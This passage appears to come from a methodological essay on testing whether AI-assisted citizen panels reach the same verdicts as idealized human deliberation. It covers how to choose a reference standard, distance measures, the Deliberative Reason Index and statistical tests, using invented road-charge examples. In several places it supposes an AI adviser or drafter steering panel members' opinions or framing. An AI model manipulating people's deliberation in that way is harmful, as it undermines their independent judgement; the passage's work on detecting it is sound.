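Organisers could defend several combinations of these choices, and the combinations may produce different verdicts. *On the limits of idealized values* makes the philosophical version of this argument. Under the theories it criticises, an idealized person's conclusion determines what is valuable, so nobody can choose the best idealization by checking which one reaches the right answer.

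Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the ideal, including giving the idealized person full information. But people may reach different values if they learn the same facts in a different order, and some information changes people in ways that are hard to classify. For example, a novel might contain no falsehoods but reliably turn altruists into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing, while someone who has read it may think it gave them an insight. Reflective equilibrium has a similar problem, because someone has to decide how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions.

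Another way is to let people choose the procedure they prefer. But people can be torn about procedures just as they are about policies, and they may choose a bad one. Asking what procedure their idealized selves would choose is circular, and almost any procedure can pass this test. For example, someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips may sincerely say that the brainwashing helped them see the truth.

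There is also no obvious limit to how many participants the ideal should include or how long they should deliberate. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, one can always ask why it should not be a hundred copies or a billion years. A city has the same difficulty with its panels, although its budget will limit their size and length.

Carlsmith thinks the differences may disappear with enough reflection, but does not assume they will. Organisers of city panels can partly test this by varying the procedure and seeing whether the verdicts change.

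A second reply is to tolerate some disagreement. Carlsmith expects very few of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. Similarly, panels with very different designs might disagree about the road charge but all refuse to bar residents of the poorer suburbs from the centre. If so, organisers could be more confident about which outcomes are divergent than about the correct adoption rate.

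A commenter on the essay suggests improving conditions in small steps, with people endorsing each step before taking the next, so that no one has to define the final ideal in advance. But the commenter warns that even early steps can change the balance of power in a group. For instance, if a city starts by adding more experts to its panels, those experts may have a large say in what counts as the next improvement.

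Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which idealized selves to listen to, and that no fact about those selves determines the choice. A city likewise has to choose its standard and defend it, perhaps by arguing that residents would accept the results even when they disliked them.

Some survey evidence supports this kind of acceptance. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 online workers in the United States whether good social policy could come from each of seven mechanisms, including democracy, long thought and a debate between well-intentioned experts. One scenario described a future society whose members were smarter than anyone today, better educated than professors and determined to find the best solution. Even when respondents imagined that a mechanism in this society reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, average agreement stayed positive for every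 mechanism except relying on friends and family.

These results give some support to deferring to deliberation in general, but they offer little help in choosing a particular form of it, because respondents approved of nearly every mechanism. Most also expected the mechanisms to end up somewhat closer to their own views, which may partly explain their approval. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe also warn that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, and the sample was not nationally representative. *Aligned with who* summarises a 2023 follow-up survey, from which the researchers concluded that people may be open to aligning AI systems to reflection procedures. However, it is much easier to accept a hypothetical verdict in a survey than a real one that requires paying a road charge.

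### When better conditions make deliberation worse

Some alignment researchers worry that human deliberation may be safe only because of the constraints people normally face, so more time, information and freedom may not always improve it. In one of their examples, someone wants to make themselves 100% certain that God exists before they think any further. They can't, so they keep thinking and eventually realise that it would have been a bad idea. If they had been able to edit their own beliefs directly, they would never have found this out.

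A panel could make a milder version of this mistake. If its members control their own programme, a majority could vote on the first morning to send the sceptical experts home. A fixed timetable would have made them listen to the sceptics, and some might have changed their minds. Reference panels should therefore keep some ordinary constraints, such as a programme that members cannot cut short and a final vote that they cannot hold early. These rules may have less effect over months than over a weekend, as members form alliances or tire of disagreeing, so the best-resourced panel is not necessarily the best standard.

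### Testing several levels of resources

Organisers can choose reference panels by running human panels at several levels of resources and checking whether the outcomes stop changing as resources increase. If they do, organisers have some reason to think that further improvements of the same kind would change little.

Suppose the city runs panels that meet for one, three or nine days. The one-day panels get a short leaflet. The three-day panels get a full briefing, a facilitator and one session with experts. The nine-day panels meet over several weeks and can call experts back or ask for more evidence. Organisers draw members from the same pool and use the same ballot and decision rule throughout. Some panels consider the road charge, and others consider closing the shopping street to cars.

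| Length | Adopt charge | Adopt with exemptions | Reject charge | Divergent outcome | Approve street closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 34% | 24% | 37% | 5% | 26% |
| Three days | 48% | 30% | 20% | 2% | 38% |
| Nine days | 50% | 30% | 18% | 2% | 50% |

The road-charge outcomes change little after three days. Moving from one day to three changes the adoption rate by 14 points and the rejection rate by 17, but moving from three days to nine changes each by only 2. Three-day panels might be a good enough standard for this question, and they are much cheaper. Approval of the street closure, however, rises by 12 points with each increase in panel length. There is no sign in these figures that it would stop at 50%, so nine-day panels cannot yet represent the ideal on that question.

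Each step should multiply the resources by about the same factor. If the third level had been four days instead of nine, a small change might only have shown that one extra day makes little difference.

Organisers also need enough panels to tell whether outcomes have settled or only appear to have settled by chance. They can use the equivalence test described earlier. With 100 panels at each level, the 90% interval for the last change in adoption runs from −9.6 to 13.6 points, which extends beyond a 10-point margin. If the observed rates stay the same, organisers would need 212 panels at each level for the interval to fit. With three levels and twelve members per panel, that is 7,632 people for one question. A city with less money could run two levels or accept a wider margin, but it would have weaker evidence that the outcomes had settled.

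If the outcomes have not settled, the city can add a 27-day level or claim only that AI-assisted panels match nine-day human panels, leaving open whether they match idealized deliberation. Historical evidence suggests that some questions will settle quickly. Fishkin and Luskin report that a Danish deliberative poll before the 2000 referendum on the euro produced no appreciable change in voting intentions. They attribute this to six earlier referendums on European matters, which had left the public comparatively well informed.

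The levels also help to explain why AI-assisted panels differ from the standard. In the invented example, AI-assisted panels approve the street closure 42% of the time, between the human rates for three and nine days, so they may be getting part of the benefit of a longer process. But they reject the road charge only 8% of the time, whereas human rejections levelled off at about 18%. More deliberation of the same kind probably wouldn't explain that difference, so the remaining explanations are better information or steering by the AI system.

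Settled outcomes can still be wrong if every level shares the same flaw. Suppose all the panels read a briefing from the city's transport department, and the share adopting the charge settles at 50%. Organisers then repeat the nine-day panels with an equally careful briefing from a different team, and 36% adopt it. With a 10-point margin, the AI-assisted panels' adoption rate of 58% would pass against the first result, which is 8 points away, and fail against the second, which is 22 points away.

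Organisers should therefore vary the most disputable choices, especially the briefing and the experts, at the highest level they can afford. If the verdicts barely change, the choice of standard matters less than Carlsmith's argument suggests it might. If they change a lot, organisers should report a separate comparison for each standard, since averaging the two adoption rates would give 43%, which neither set of panels produced.

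### Using archived deliberative polls

Using past deliberative polls is much cheaper than holding new ones. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. They found that conversations with chatbots tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 such polls, so researchers have many questions to choose from.

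Polls can go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other topics, because the relevant information had changed within a few years, and they expect that many of the questions they kept will soon need new polls too. If people who use an AI system today reach different conclusions from people who deliberated in 2019, the difference may come from changes since then. Comparing changes in opinion, as Hewitt and colleagues did, helps when people have merely started from a different position, but not when the best arguments have changed.

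Most polls also cover one country, and their results may not apply elsewhere. The poll on AI chatbots, though, included 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab. But *DeliberationBench* used only the American participants, and everyone who talked to its chatbots was also American. Hewitt and colleagues add that the method comes from Western liberal democratic traditions, and that people from communitarian or Confucian traditions may have a different idea of desirable influence.

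Researchers who use an archived poll are also limited to the briefing its participants received. Experts chose what to include in it, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make that choice from a neutral standpoint. Organisers of new panels can try a second briefing and measure the difference, but researchers using an archived poll can only read the original and judge whether it seems fair.

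Archived polls are least suitable for comparing distributions of panel outcomes. The small groups in a 500-person poll do not return separate verdicts and all hear the same experts, so researchers cannot treat them as 40 independent panels. The poll provides good evidence about how average opinion changed, but very little about how often a new panel would reject the charge.

A difference from an archived poll does not necessarily count against the AI system. Hewitt and colleagues note that a chatbot might move people in the opposite direction because it gives them better information than the poll did. They recommend investigating each large difference individually, and they are especially concerned about differences that would benefit the company behind the model.

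## Choosing a measure of distance between outcomes

The choice of measure can decide whether two sets of outcomes look close. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared real answers to survey questions on economics with the answers language models gave when asked to respond as members of the public might. The models included base models, which are not trained to act as assistants. On Wasserstein distance, the base models came closer to the real answers than a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. On total variation distance, the same answers did so in only 11 of 21. The answer options had a natural order, and Wasserstein distance penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

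### Total variation distance

Let pᵢ be the share of reference panels that reach outcome i and qᵢ the share of AI-assisted panels that do. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the road-charge example it is ½ (0.08 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.10. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as the smallest share of probability that would have to move between categories to make the distributions match, so here ten in every hundred AI-assisted panels would have to change their verdict. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes, which is why the best rule for telling the two kinds of panel apart from a single verdict had a gap of 10 points.

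Total variation is easy to interpret and requires no assumptions about which outcomes resemble each other, but it gives every change of verdict equal weight. The doubled rate of divergent outcomes accounts for only 0.01 of the total distance of 0.10. If those two extra panels in every hundred had adopted the charge instead, the distance would still be 0.10.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

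Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. From the human distribution to the AI-assisted one it is

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which gives about 0.058 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It responds to ratios, so the fall in rejections from 18% to 8% has a large effect. In the other direction, from AI-assisted to human, the result is 0.049. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to this asymmetry because swapping the two distributions could change the conclusion.

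Rare outcomes cause a more serious problem. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) explains that the divergence is infinite if an outcome occurs in the first distribution and never in the second. With 50 panels of each kind, there is a 32% chance that at least one AI-assisted panel reaches a divergent outcome and no reference panel does. The divergence from the AI-assisted sample to the human one would then be infinite, even though the true value is 0.049.

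Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M, and averaging the results:

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, for opinions without a natural order. In this example the divergence is about 0.013 and the distance is 0.11, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

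### Wasserstein distance and the cost of each outcome

Neither divergence takes account of how serious an outcome is. Wasserstein distance can, because someone first specifies how far apart each pair of outcomes is. It is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving a share of panels costs that share multiplied by the distance:

W = min Σ Tᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between outcomes i and j, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of panels moved from i to j.

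Suppose the city puts the three ordinary verdicts in the order adopt, exemptions, reject, with a distance of 1 between neighbours, and sets the distance from any of them to a divergent outcome at 10. Turning the human distribution into the AI-assisted one requires moving 8% of panels from rejection to adoption, which adds 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 to the distance between the distributions. It also requires moving 2% from rejection to a divergent outcome, which adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. The total is 0.36, and more than half of it comes from the rare outcome.

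To see how much each measure responds to this outcome, we can again suppose that the two extra panels in every hundred had adopted the charge.

| Measure | AI-assisted panels as they are | If the extra divergent panels had adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Kullback–Leibler, human to AI-assisted | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Wasserstein | 0.36 | 0.20 |

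Only Wasserstein distance changes much, because it depends on the chosen distance of 10. That choice is a value judgement, since it implies that one more divergent outcome is as serious as ten panels switching from adoption to exemptions. The rare outcome would contribute 0.04 of a total of 0.20 if the distance were 2, and 2.00 of 2.16 if it were 100. No data can show which distance is right, so organisers should choose the distances before they see results, preferably with residents' help, and report results for several plausible choices.

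In an extreme example, Gibbs and Su compare a distribution that is always at 0 with one that is at n with probability 1/n and otherwise at 0. As n grows, total variation shrinks towards zero, but Wasserstein distance stays at 1, because the rare outcome moves further away as quickly as it becomes less likely. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example of the opposite kind, in which probability ripples more and more finely around a uniform distribution. Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero because the probability has less and less far to move, but total variation does not. Panels that set the amount of the charge could produce a similar result. If every reference panel chose $10.00 and every AI-assisted panel chose $10.01, total variation would be 1, its maximum, and Wasserstein distance would be one cent.

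Wasserstein distance also suits rankings, where the distance between two rankings can be the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one into the other. It is less suitable when nobody can say which options are close to each other. Hong and colleagues point out that this is true of many multiple-choice answers, and it might also be true of a choice between three bus operators.

Even with well-chosen distances, the measure doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. If AI help reduced divergent outcomes from 2% to none, moving those panels would also add 0.20 to the measure, so the rate of divergent outcomes still needs its own one-sided test.

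### Comparing written recommendations

Coders who sort written recommendations into categories should not know which panels had AI help. Two coders should sort the same texts, so that organisers can calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is how often they agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of texts and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.67. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a language model to sort free-text answers, and its agreement with an expert was 0.66.

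Careless coding makes the two sets look more alike. If coders put 20% of the texts into the four road-charge categories at random, the expected total variation falls from 0.10 to 0.08, which makes equivalence easier to claim. Differences in writing style can make the sets look less alike. An AI drafter might turn a panel's vague wish to help some drivers into a firm-sounding clause that coders count as an exemption, while they might code the same wish in a resident's clumsier wording as plain adoption.

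Embeddings avoid the need for categories. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. If X and X′ are the lists for two randomly chosen reference recommendations, and Y and Y′ those for two AI-assisted ones, the energy distance is

2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X′ − X‖ − E‖Y′ − Y‖

where E stands for an average and ‖ ‖ for the distance between two lists. It measures how much further apart texts are across the two sources than within them. The same calculation works for verdicts. On the road-charge cost scale, the average distance is 1.275 between a reference panel and an AI-assisted one, 1.160 between two reference panels and 1.350 between two AI-assisted ones. The energy distance is 2 × 1.275 − 1.160 − 1.350 = 0.040.

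Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a measure of similarity, k, instead of a distance:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Suppose the kernel k is 1 when two panels reach the same kind of outcome and 0 otherwise. Two reference panels match 37.3% of the time, two AI-assisted panels match 43.4% of the time, and a reference panel and an AI-assisted panel match 39.5% of the time, so MMD² is about 0.017. For full texts, k would depend on how close their embeddings are.

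Both measures can register a difference in length or tone as a difference in policy. High similarity can also mislead, because all the texts discuss the same road charge. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found a similar problem when they compared models' errors in simulating different demographic groups. Errors for unrelated groups shared the model's general bias, so their median cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A score of 0.84 meant very little until the researchers had measured this baseline.

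Organisers can also train a classifier, a program that guesses which source each text came from, and test it on texts it has not seen. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) estimates total variation as 1 minus twice the classifier's error rate. For single road-charge verdicts, the best possible classifier is wrong 45% of the time, which gives 0.10, as before. A weaker classifier makes more mistakes, which lowers the estimate, so a low estimate may only mean that the classifier is poor. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) also suggests using classifiers to approximate total variation.

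Like any distinguisher, a classifier can detect differences in style. If an AI drafter uses the same phrase in every recommendation and the classifier detects it, the estimated distance could be 1 even if both sets of panels made identical decisions. Banning the AI system from drafting may not fully solve this. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) cites evidence that writing with language models makes people's own language more uniform.

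To estimate the effect of style, organisers could ask the AI drafter to reword the reference recommendations without changing their content, then measure the distance between the originals and the reworded versions. After checking that the rewording had not removed any exemption or condition, they could compare the reworded texts with the AI-assisted ones.

### Measuring what happens inside a panel

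Two panels can both adopt the charge, one by seven votes to five and the other unanimously. If AI help made unanimous adoption more common, comparing only the verdicts would not show it.

When members rate their support on a single scale, the standard deviation within each panel measures how much they disagree. For a longer survey, Flechtner uses the mean pairwise distance between participants:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

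Here n is the number of participants, xᵢ is the list of one participant's standardised answers, and the sum covers every pair of participants. Across twelve citizens' assemblies, the distance fell from 18.78 before deliberation to 17.57 afterwards. The distance usually grows with the number of questions, so organisers should compare only panels that answered the same survey.

A fall in diversity may mean that members have learned from one another or merely that they have given in. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) helps to distinguish these by checking whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do. Participants rate statements about the issue and rank the policy options. For each pair, researchers calculate two Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two people's answers and run from −1 to 1. The formula, as Flechtner gives it, is

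DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)| over all pairs

where ρ is the correlation, C stands for ratings of the considerations and P for rankings of the options.

Suppose a cyclist, a nurse and a shopkeeper rate four statements from 1 to 4, where 4 means strong agreement, and then rank the options.

| Member | Traffic harms children's health | Drivers should pay for congestion | The charge would hurt small shops | Some drivers need financial help | Ranking of options |
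|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Adopt, exemptions, reject |
| Nurse | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Exemptions, adopt, reject |
| Shopkeeper | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Reject, exemptions, adopt |

The correlations for each pair are as follows.

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and nurse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nurse and shopkeeper | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cyclist and shopkeeper | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

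The average gap is 0.067, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.067 = 0.87. The score is high even though the cyclist and the shopkeeper disagree about everything, because their preferences differ as much as their reasons do.

Now suppose the shopkeeper reads a persuasive AI draft and switches to the nurse's ranking without changing any rating. The gaps become 0.1, 1.4 and 1.5, and the DRI falls to −1.0. The mean pairwise distance between the unstandardised answers falls from 4.20 to 3.75. The panel now agrees more about the policy, but the shopkeeper's ranking no longer fits the reasons they give. Flechtner gives the index's range as −1 to 1, although the formula can fall to −3 for two people who agree on every consideration and rank the options in opposite orders.

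Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, stress that the index does not measure consensus. They applied it to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in 16. At a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the jury met, its members agreed much more about the considerations than about what to do with the road. After deliberation, they agreed on both to about the same extent.

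A panel can have a high DRI even if its members did not reason independently. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the index could rise if participants unconsciously adopted a framework from experts, though they think this is unlikely when participants hear diverse perspectives. Such adoption may be more likely if all twelve members of a panel consult the same AI adviser.

Random answers can also score well. If both correlations are near zero, the gap between them is small, which the formula counts as consistency. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) simulated a version of the index that correlates each consideration with each option across participants, separately in each half of a group. Completely random answers scored 0.39 on average in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. With a correction that gives less weight to gaps between correlations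 below 0.2, these averages fell to 0.13 and −0.09.

The number of options matters more in the version that compares pairs of participants. With 30 considerations, random answers would score about 0.1 if there were five options and nearly 0.4 if there were ten. The *deliberr* software (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) uses a corrected formula by default and can test whether the link between considerations and preferences is stronger than chance.

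### Why identical processes appear to differ

Organisers never observe the true outcome distributions, only samples from them. If they ran two sets of 50 reference panels under identical conditions, the two sets would rarely produce exactly the same percentages. Distances cannot be negative, so these chance differences do not cancel out. For two samples of n panels from the same distribution, the average observed total variation is approximately

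Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (πn))

| Panels in each set | Average observed distance between two human sets | Average observed distance between human and AI-assisted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| True distance | 0 | 0.10 |

With 50 panels in each set, the measured distance between two sets of human panels is, on average, larger than the true distance between human and AI-assisted panels. An organiser who measured a distance of 0.12 and attributed it to the AI system could easily be wrong.

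The bias grows with the number of categories. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017) shows that, for equally common categories, it grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of categories to sample size. If coders sorted recommendations into 30 equally common categories, two sets of 50 human panels would differ by about 0.4 from this bias alone. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) gives an example from survey experiments in which six features with three values each produce 729 combinations. Most combinations would never occur in a small sample, and a distance measure may count these gaps as real differences.

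Wasserstein distance has the same bias, and placing rare outcomes far from the others makes it noisier. On the road-charge scale, chance differences in the number of divergent outcomes would add about 0.21 to the average distance between two sets of 50 human panels, as much as the real doubling adds to the true distance between human and AI-assisted panels.

Comparing embeddings can require even larger samples. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) studies a measure that compares the averages and covariances of two sets of embeddings. Its guarantee that the usual estimator reaches a given accuracy requires a sample size that eventually grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so a few dozen recommendations may not be enough.

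### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test shows whether an observed distance is larger than chance would normally produce. Hong and colleagues describe the procedure for survey answers, and it works in the same way for panels:

1. Calculate the distance between the reference and AI-assisted panels.
2. Put all the outcomes together and randomly divide them into two sets of the original sizes.
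3. Calculate the distance between these new sets, and repeat the shuffling thousands of times.
4. Find how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the original. This proportion is the p-value.

The shuffled sets have the same upward bias as the original ones, which makes the comparison fair. Organisers should shuffle whole panels, not individual members. If panels met in different months or heard different experts, organisers should shuffle only among panels that shared those conditions.

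Hong and colleagues used this test to compare GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, with people on 498 contentious survey questions. In every demographic group, the model's answers differed significantly from people's on at least 75% of the questions. As with any test for a difference, a non-significant result would not have shown that the answers were equivalent.

A bootstrap interval describes how uncertain the estimated distance is. Organisers repeatedly draw new samples from the observed panels, allowing the same panel to appear more than once, and recalculate the distance each time. They can then report the range that contains the middle 90% of results. Hung warns that this does not remove the bias, because the observed data already contain chance differences and resampling adds more.

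The usual correction is to double the observed distance and subtract the bootstrap average. If the observed distance were 0.16 and the average 0.20, the corrected distance would be 0.12. But if the observed distance were 0.05 and the average 0.13, the corrected distance would be −0.03, which is impossible because distances can't be negative.

It is usually better to calculate an interval for the signed difference in each outcome's rate. Chance errors in these differences cancel out on average, and the intervals also show which outcomes have become more or less common. A single distance is still a useful summary if organisers also report the distance that shuffled panels would give. If they use a bootstrap interval for the distance to claim equivalence, its upper end must fall below the margin. The distance's upward bias then makes equivalence harder to establish, so the main risk is rejecting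 a harmless AI system.

The best measure depends on what the organisers are comparing.

| What organisers compare | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with no natural order | Total variation | Gives little weight to rare outcomes |
| Rankings, amounts or verdicts of unequal seriousness | Wasserstein distance | Depends on the chosen costs |
| Recommendations sorted into categories | Total variation after blind coding | Careless coding hides differences |
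| Full texts | Energy distance, MMD or a classifier | Confuses style with content |
| Disagreement within panels | Standard deviation or mean pairwise distance | Does not show why members agree |
| Fit between reasons and preferences | DRI with a correction for random answers | Can reward a framework that an AI system supplied |
| Divergent outcomes | A separate one-sided test of their rate | Needs many panels |

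## Measuring how much human panels differ from one another

Suppose the city hires three teams to run well-resourced panels on the road charge. The teams follow the same written plan, but each writes its own briefing, recruits its own members and employs its own facilitators. Suppose also that each team runs so many panels that chance differences between samples become negligible.

| Panels | Adopt | Adopt with exemptions | Reject | Divergent outcome |
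|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50% | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| Team B | 44% | 32% | 22% | 2% |
| Team C | 56% | 28% | 14% | 2% |
| AI-assisted | 58% | 30% | 8% | 4% |

The total variation distance is 0.06 between teams A and B, 0.06 between A and C, and 0.12 between B and C. The average, 0.08, is the human baseline distance, meaning the distance between sets of human panels run under the same conditions. The AI-assisted panels are 0.10 from team A, 0.16 from team B and 0.06 from team C, an average of about 0.11.

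If the city had hired only team A, it might have attributed the whole distance of 0.10 to the AI system. With three teams, it can see that replacing one careful human team with another can make as much difference. No AI-assisted process could stay within 0.05 of all three teams, because teams B and C are 0.12 apart. Organisers should therefore measure how much human teams differ before they make any comparison with AI, especially if they plan to scale the equivalence margin to that difference.

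The baseline accounts for only part of the difference, though. The AI-assisted panels adopt the charge slightly more often than any human team's panels, but they reject it in only 8% of cases, far below the human range of 14% to 22%. Their rate of divergent outcomes is also twice that of every human team. Organisers therefore need a baseline for each outcome as well as for the overall distance.

### How individual opinions become verdicts

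Panels differ partly because they start with different mixes of opinion. Social decision scheme theory, which Davis (1973) proposed in *Group decision and social interaction*, predicts how often groups will reach each decision, given their members' initial preferences.

Take a vote with only two options, adopt or reject. If a share p of residents favour the charge and organisers draw twelve of them at random, the probability that r members start in favour is

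π(r) = [12! / (r!(12 − r)!)] × pʳ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ʳ

A decision scheme gives d(r), the probability that a panel with r initial supporters adopts the charge. The share of panels that adopt it is then

P(adopt) = Σ π(r) d(r)

where the sum covers every r from 0 to 12. Under majority rule, d(r) is 1 when r is at least 7 and 0 otherwise. If adoption takes eight votes, d(r) is 1 only when r is at least 8. A panel might also end up following one member at random, perhaps whoever happens to speak first, in which case d(r) = r/12.

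| Residents in favour | Majority rule: adopt | Majority rule: tie | Majority rule: reject | Eight votes needed: adopt | One random member decides: adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 23% | 39% | 19% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 18% | 16% | 44% | 60% |
| 70% | 88% | 8% | 4% | 72% | 70% |
| 80% | 98% | 2% | 0.4% | 93% | 80% |

When support among residents rises by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 70%, adoption under majority rule rises by 21 points, from 67% to 88%. In this two-option case, an AI adviser could raise the adoption rate from 50% to 58% by changing the minds of only three residents in a hundred.

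Lopsided questions have the opposite problem. If support rises from 80% to 90%, the share of panels adopting the charge rises by only 2 points, because nearly all of them adopted it already. Matching verdicts on such a question are weak evidence that AI help left people's opinions unchanged, so organisers should also record individual opinions before the vote.

Large panels also vary less than small ones. If 60% of residents favour the charge, a random panel of 100 starts with a majority in favour 97% of the time, compared with 67% for a panel of twelve. Comparing large human panels with small AI-assisted ones would therefore confuse the effect of AI with the effect of size.

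A decision scheme describes how groups actually decide, which may differ from their official voting rule. A panel that must be unanimous may in practice adopt whatever most members wanted at the start. *A primer of social decision scheme theory* (Stasser, 1999) presents the theory as a way to test competing models of group influence. Researchers can record members' preferences, calculate the verdicts that each scheme predicts, and check which scheme best fits the actual verdicts.

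Mock juries provide suitable data on how much human panels differ. Researchers ran unusually many jury experiments in the 1970s, after controversial verdicts started a debate about whether American juries should have six or twelve members. *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs* (2021) uses these experiments to compare the share of volunteers who privately favoured a guilty verdict with the share of juries that returned one. It treats some form of majority rule as a reasonable description of many kinds of group decision.

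The binomial formula applies only to opinions that members formed independently before the discussion. Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017), in *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, found significant correlations between jurors' decisions in data from several states. Jurors may agree because they heard the same evidence or because they followed one another, and their final votes alone don't show which.

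### What repeated panels have found

To isolate chance, organisers would ideally have a panel deliberate twice without remembering the first time. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) came close to this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* They gave each online jury similar cases and changed the pseudonyms its members saw, so the jurors did not realise they were deliberating with the same group again.

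Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that the first few remarks could lead a group to different verdicts on similar cases. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and groups were consistent with their earlier decisions about 63% of the time. Combining the opinions of people who had not talked to each other gave a figure of about 46%. For comparison, if a jury repeated the same yes-or-no decision and reached its usual verdict three times in four, any two of its verdicts would match about 63% of the time.

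Hu and colleagues attribute part of this consistency to group polarization, in which discussion strengthens the initial majority's opinion, so a panel can be consistent without having weighed the arguments well. The 63% figure is also an imperfect measure of chance. The cases were similar but not identical, which would make juries look less consistent. Members may also have remembered their earlier conclusions, which would make juries look more consistent.

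Three citizens' juries in Scotland show how far panels can diverge when the people and places differ but the procedure hardly changes. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports on the juries, which were all asked what principles should guide decisions about windfarms. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, with the same facilitators and timetable. Coldstream had no windfarm nearby, Helensburgh had one at an early stage of planning, and Aberfeldy had a large one in operation. Jurors answered questionnaires at four points, and the researchers combined some of the questions into a scale of support for wind power from −12 to 12.

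| Jury | Members | Average at start | After hearing witnesses | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | 15 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | 14 | 0.4 | −6.6 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | 18 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

At the start, the standard deviation of the three juries' averages was 1.9 points. Random draws from a single population with the same spread of individual opinions would have given about 1.5, so the juries differed only slightly more than chance would predict. By the end, after all three had followed the same procedure, the standard deviation was 5.7, about four times what random draws would have given.

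Local circumstances may explain some of this. Helensburgh is near a nuclear submarine base that employs many people, and several jurors there repeatedly argued for nuclear power. But the recruits who did not attend in Helensburgh were mostly people who had expressed moderate support for wind energy, and the one remaining juror who favoured windfarms reported feeling like "the only one". With a single jury in each town, the effect of the town can't be separated from the effect of which fourteen people turned up. A second jury in Helensburgh would have helped separate these effects more than a jury in a fourth town.

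The witnesses also varied. Each jury heard five, but two had to be replaced in Coldstream. Thompson and colleagues think this made little difference. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) explains that witnesses in citizens' juries usually decide for themselves which information to present, so two panels can receive different briefings even if the organisers invite the same experts. These differences could matter a great deal, because about four fifths of the average fall in support for wind power across the three juries came on the day they heard the witnesses. To limit such differences on the second day, two organisers acted as information officers, who could refer jurors back to the handbook or to what the witnesses had said.

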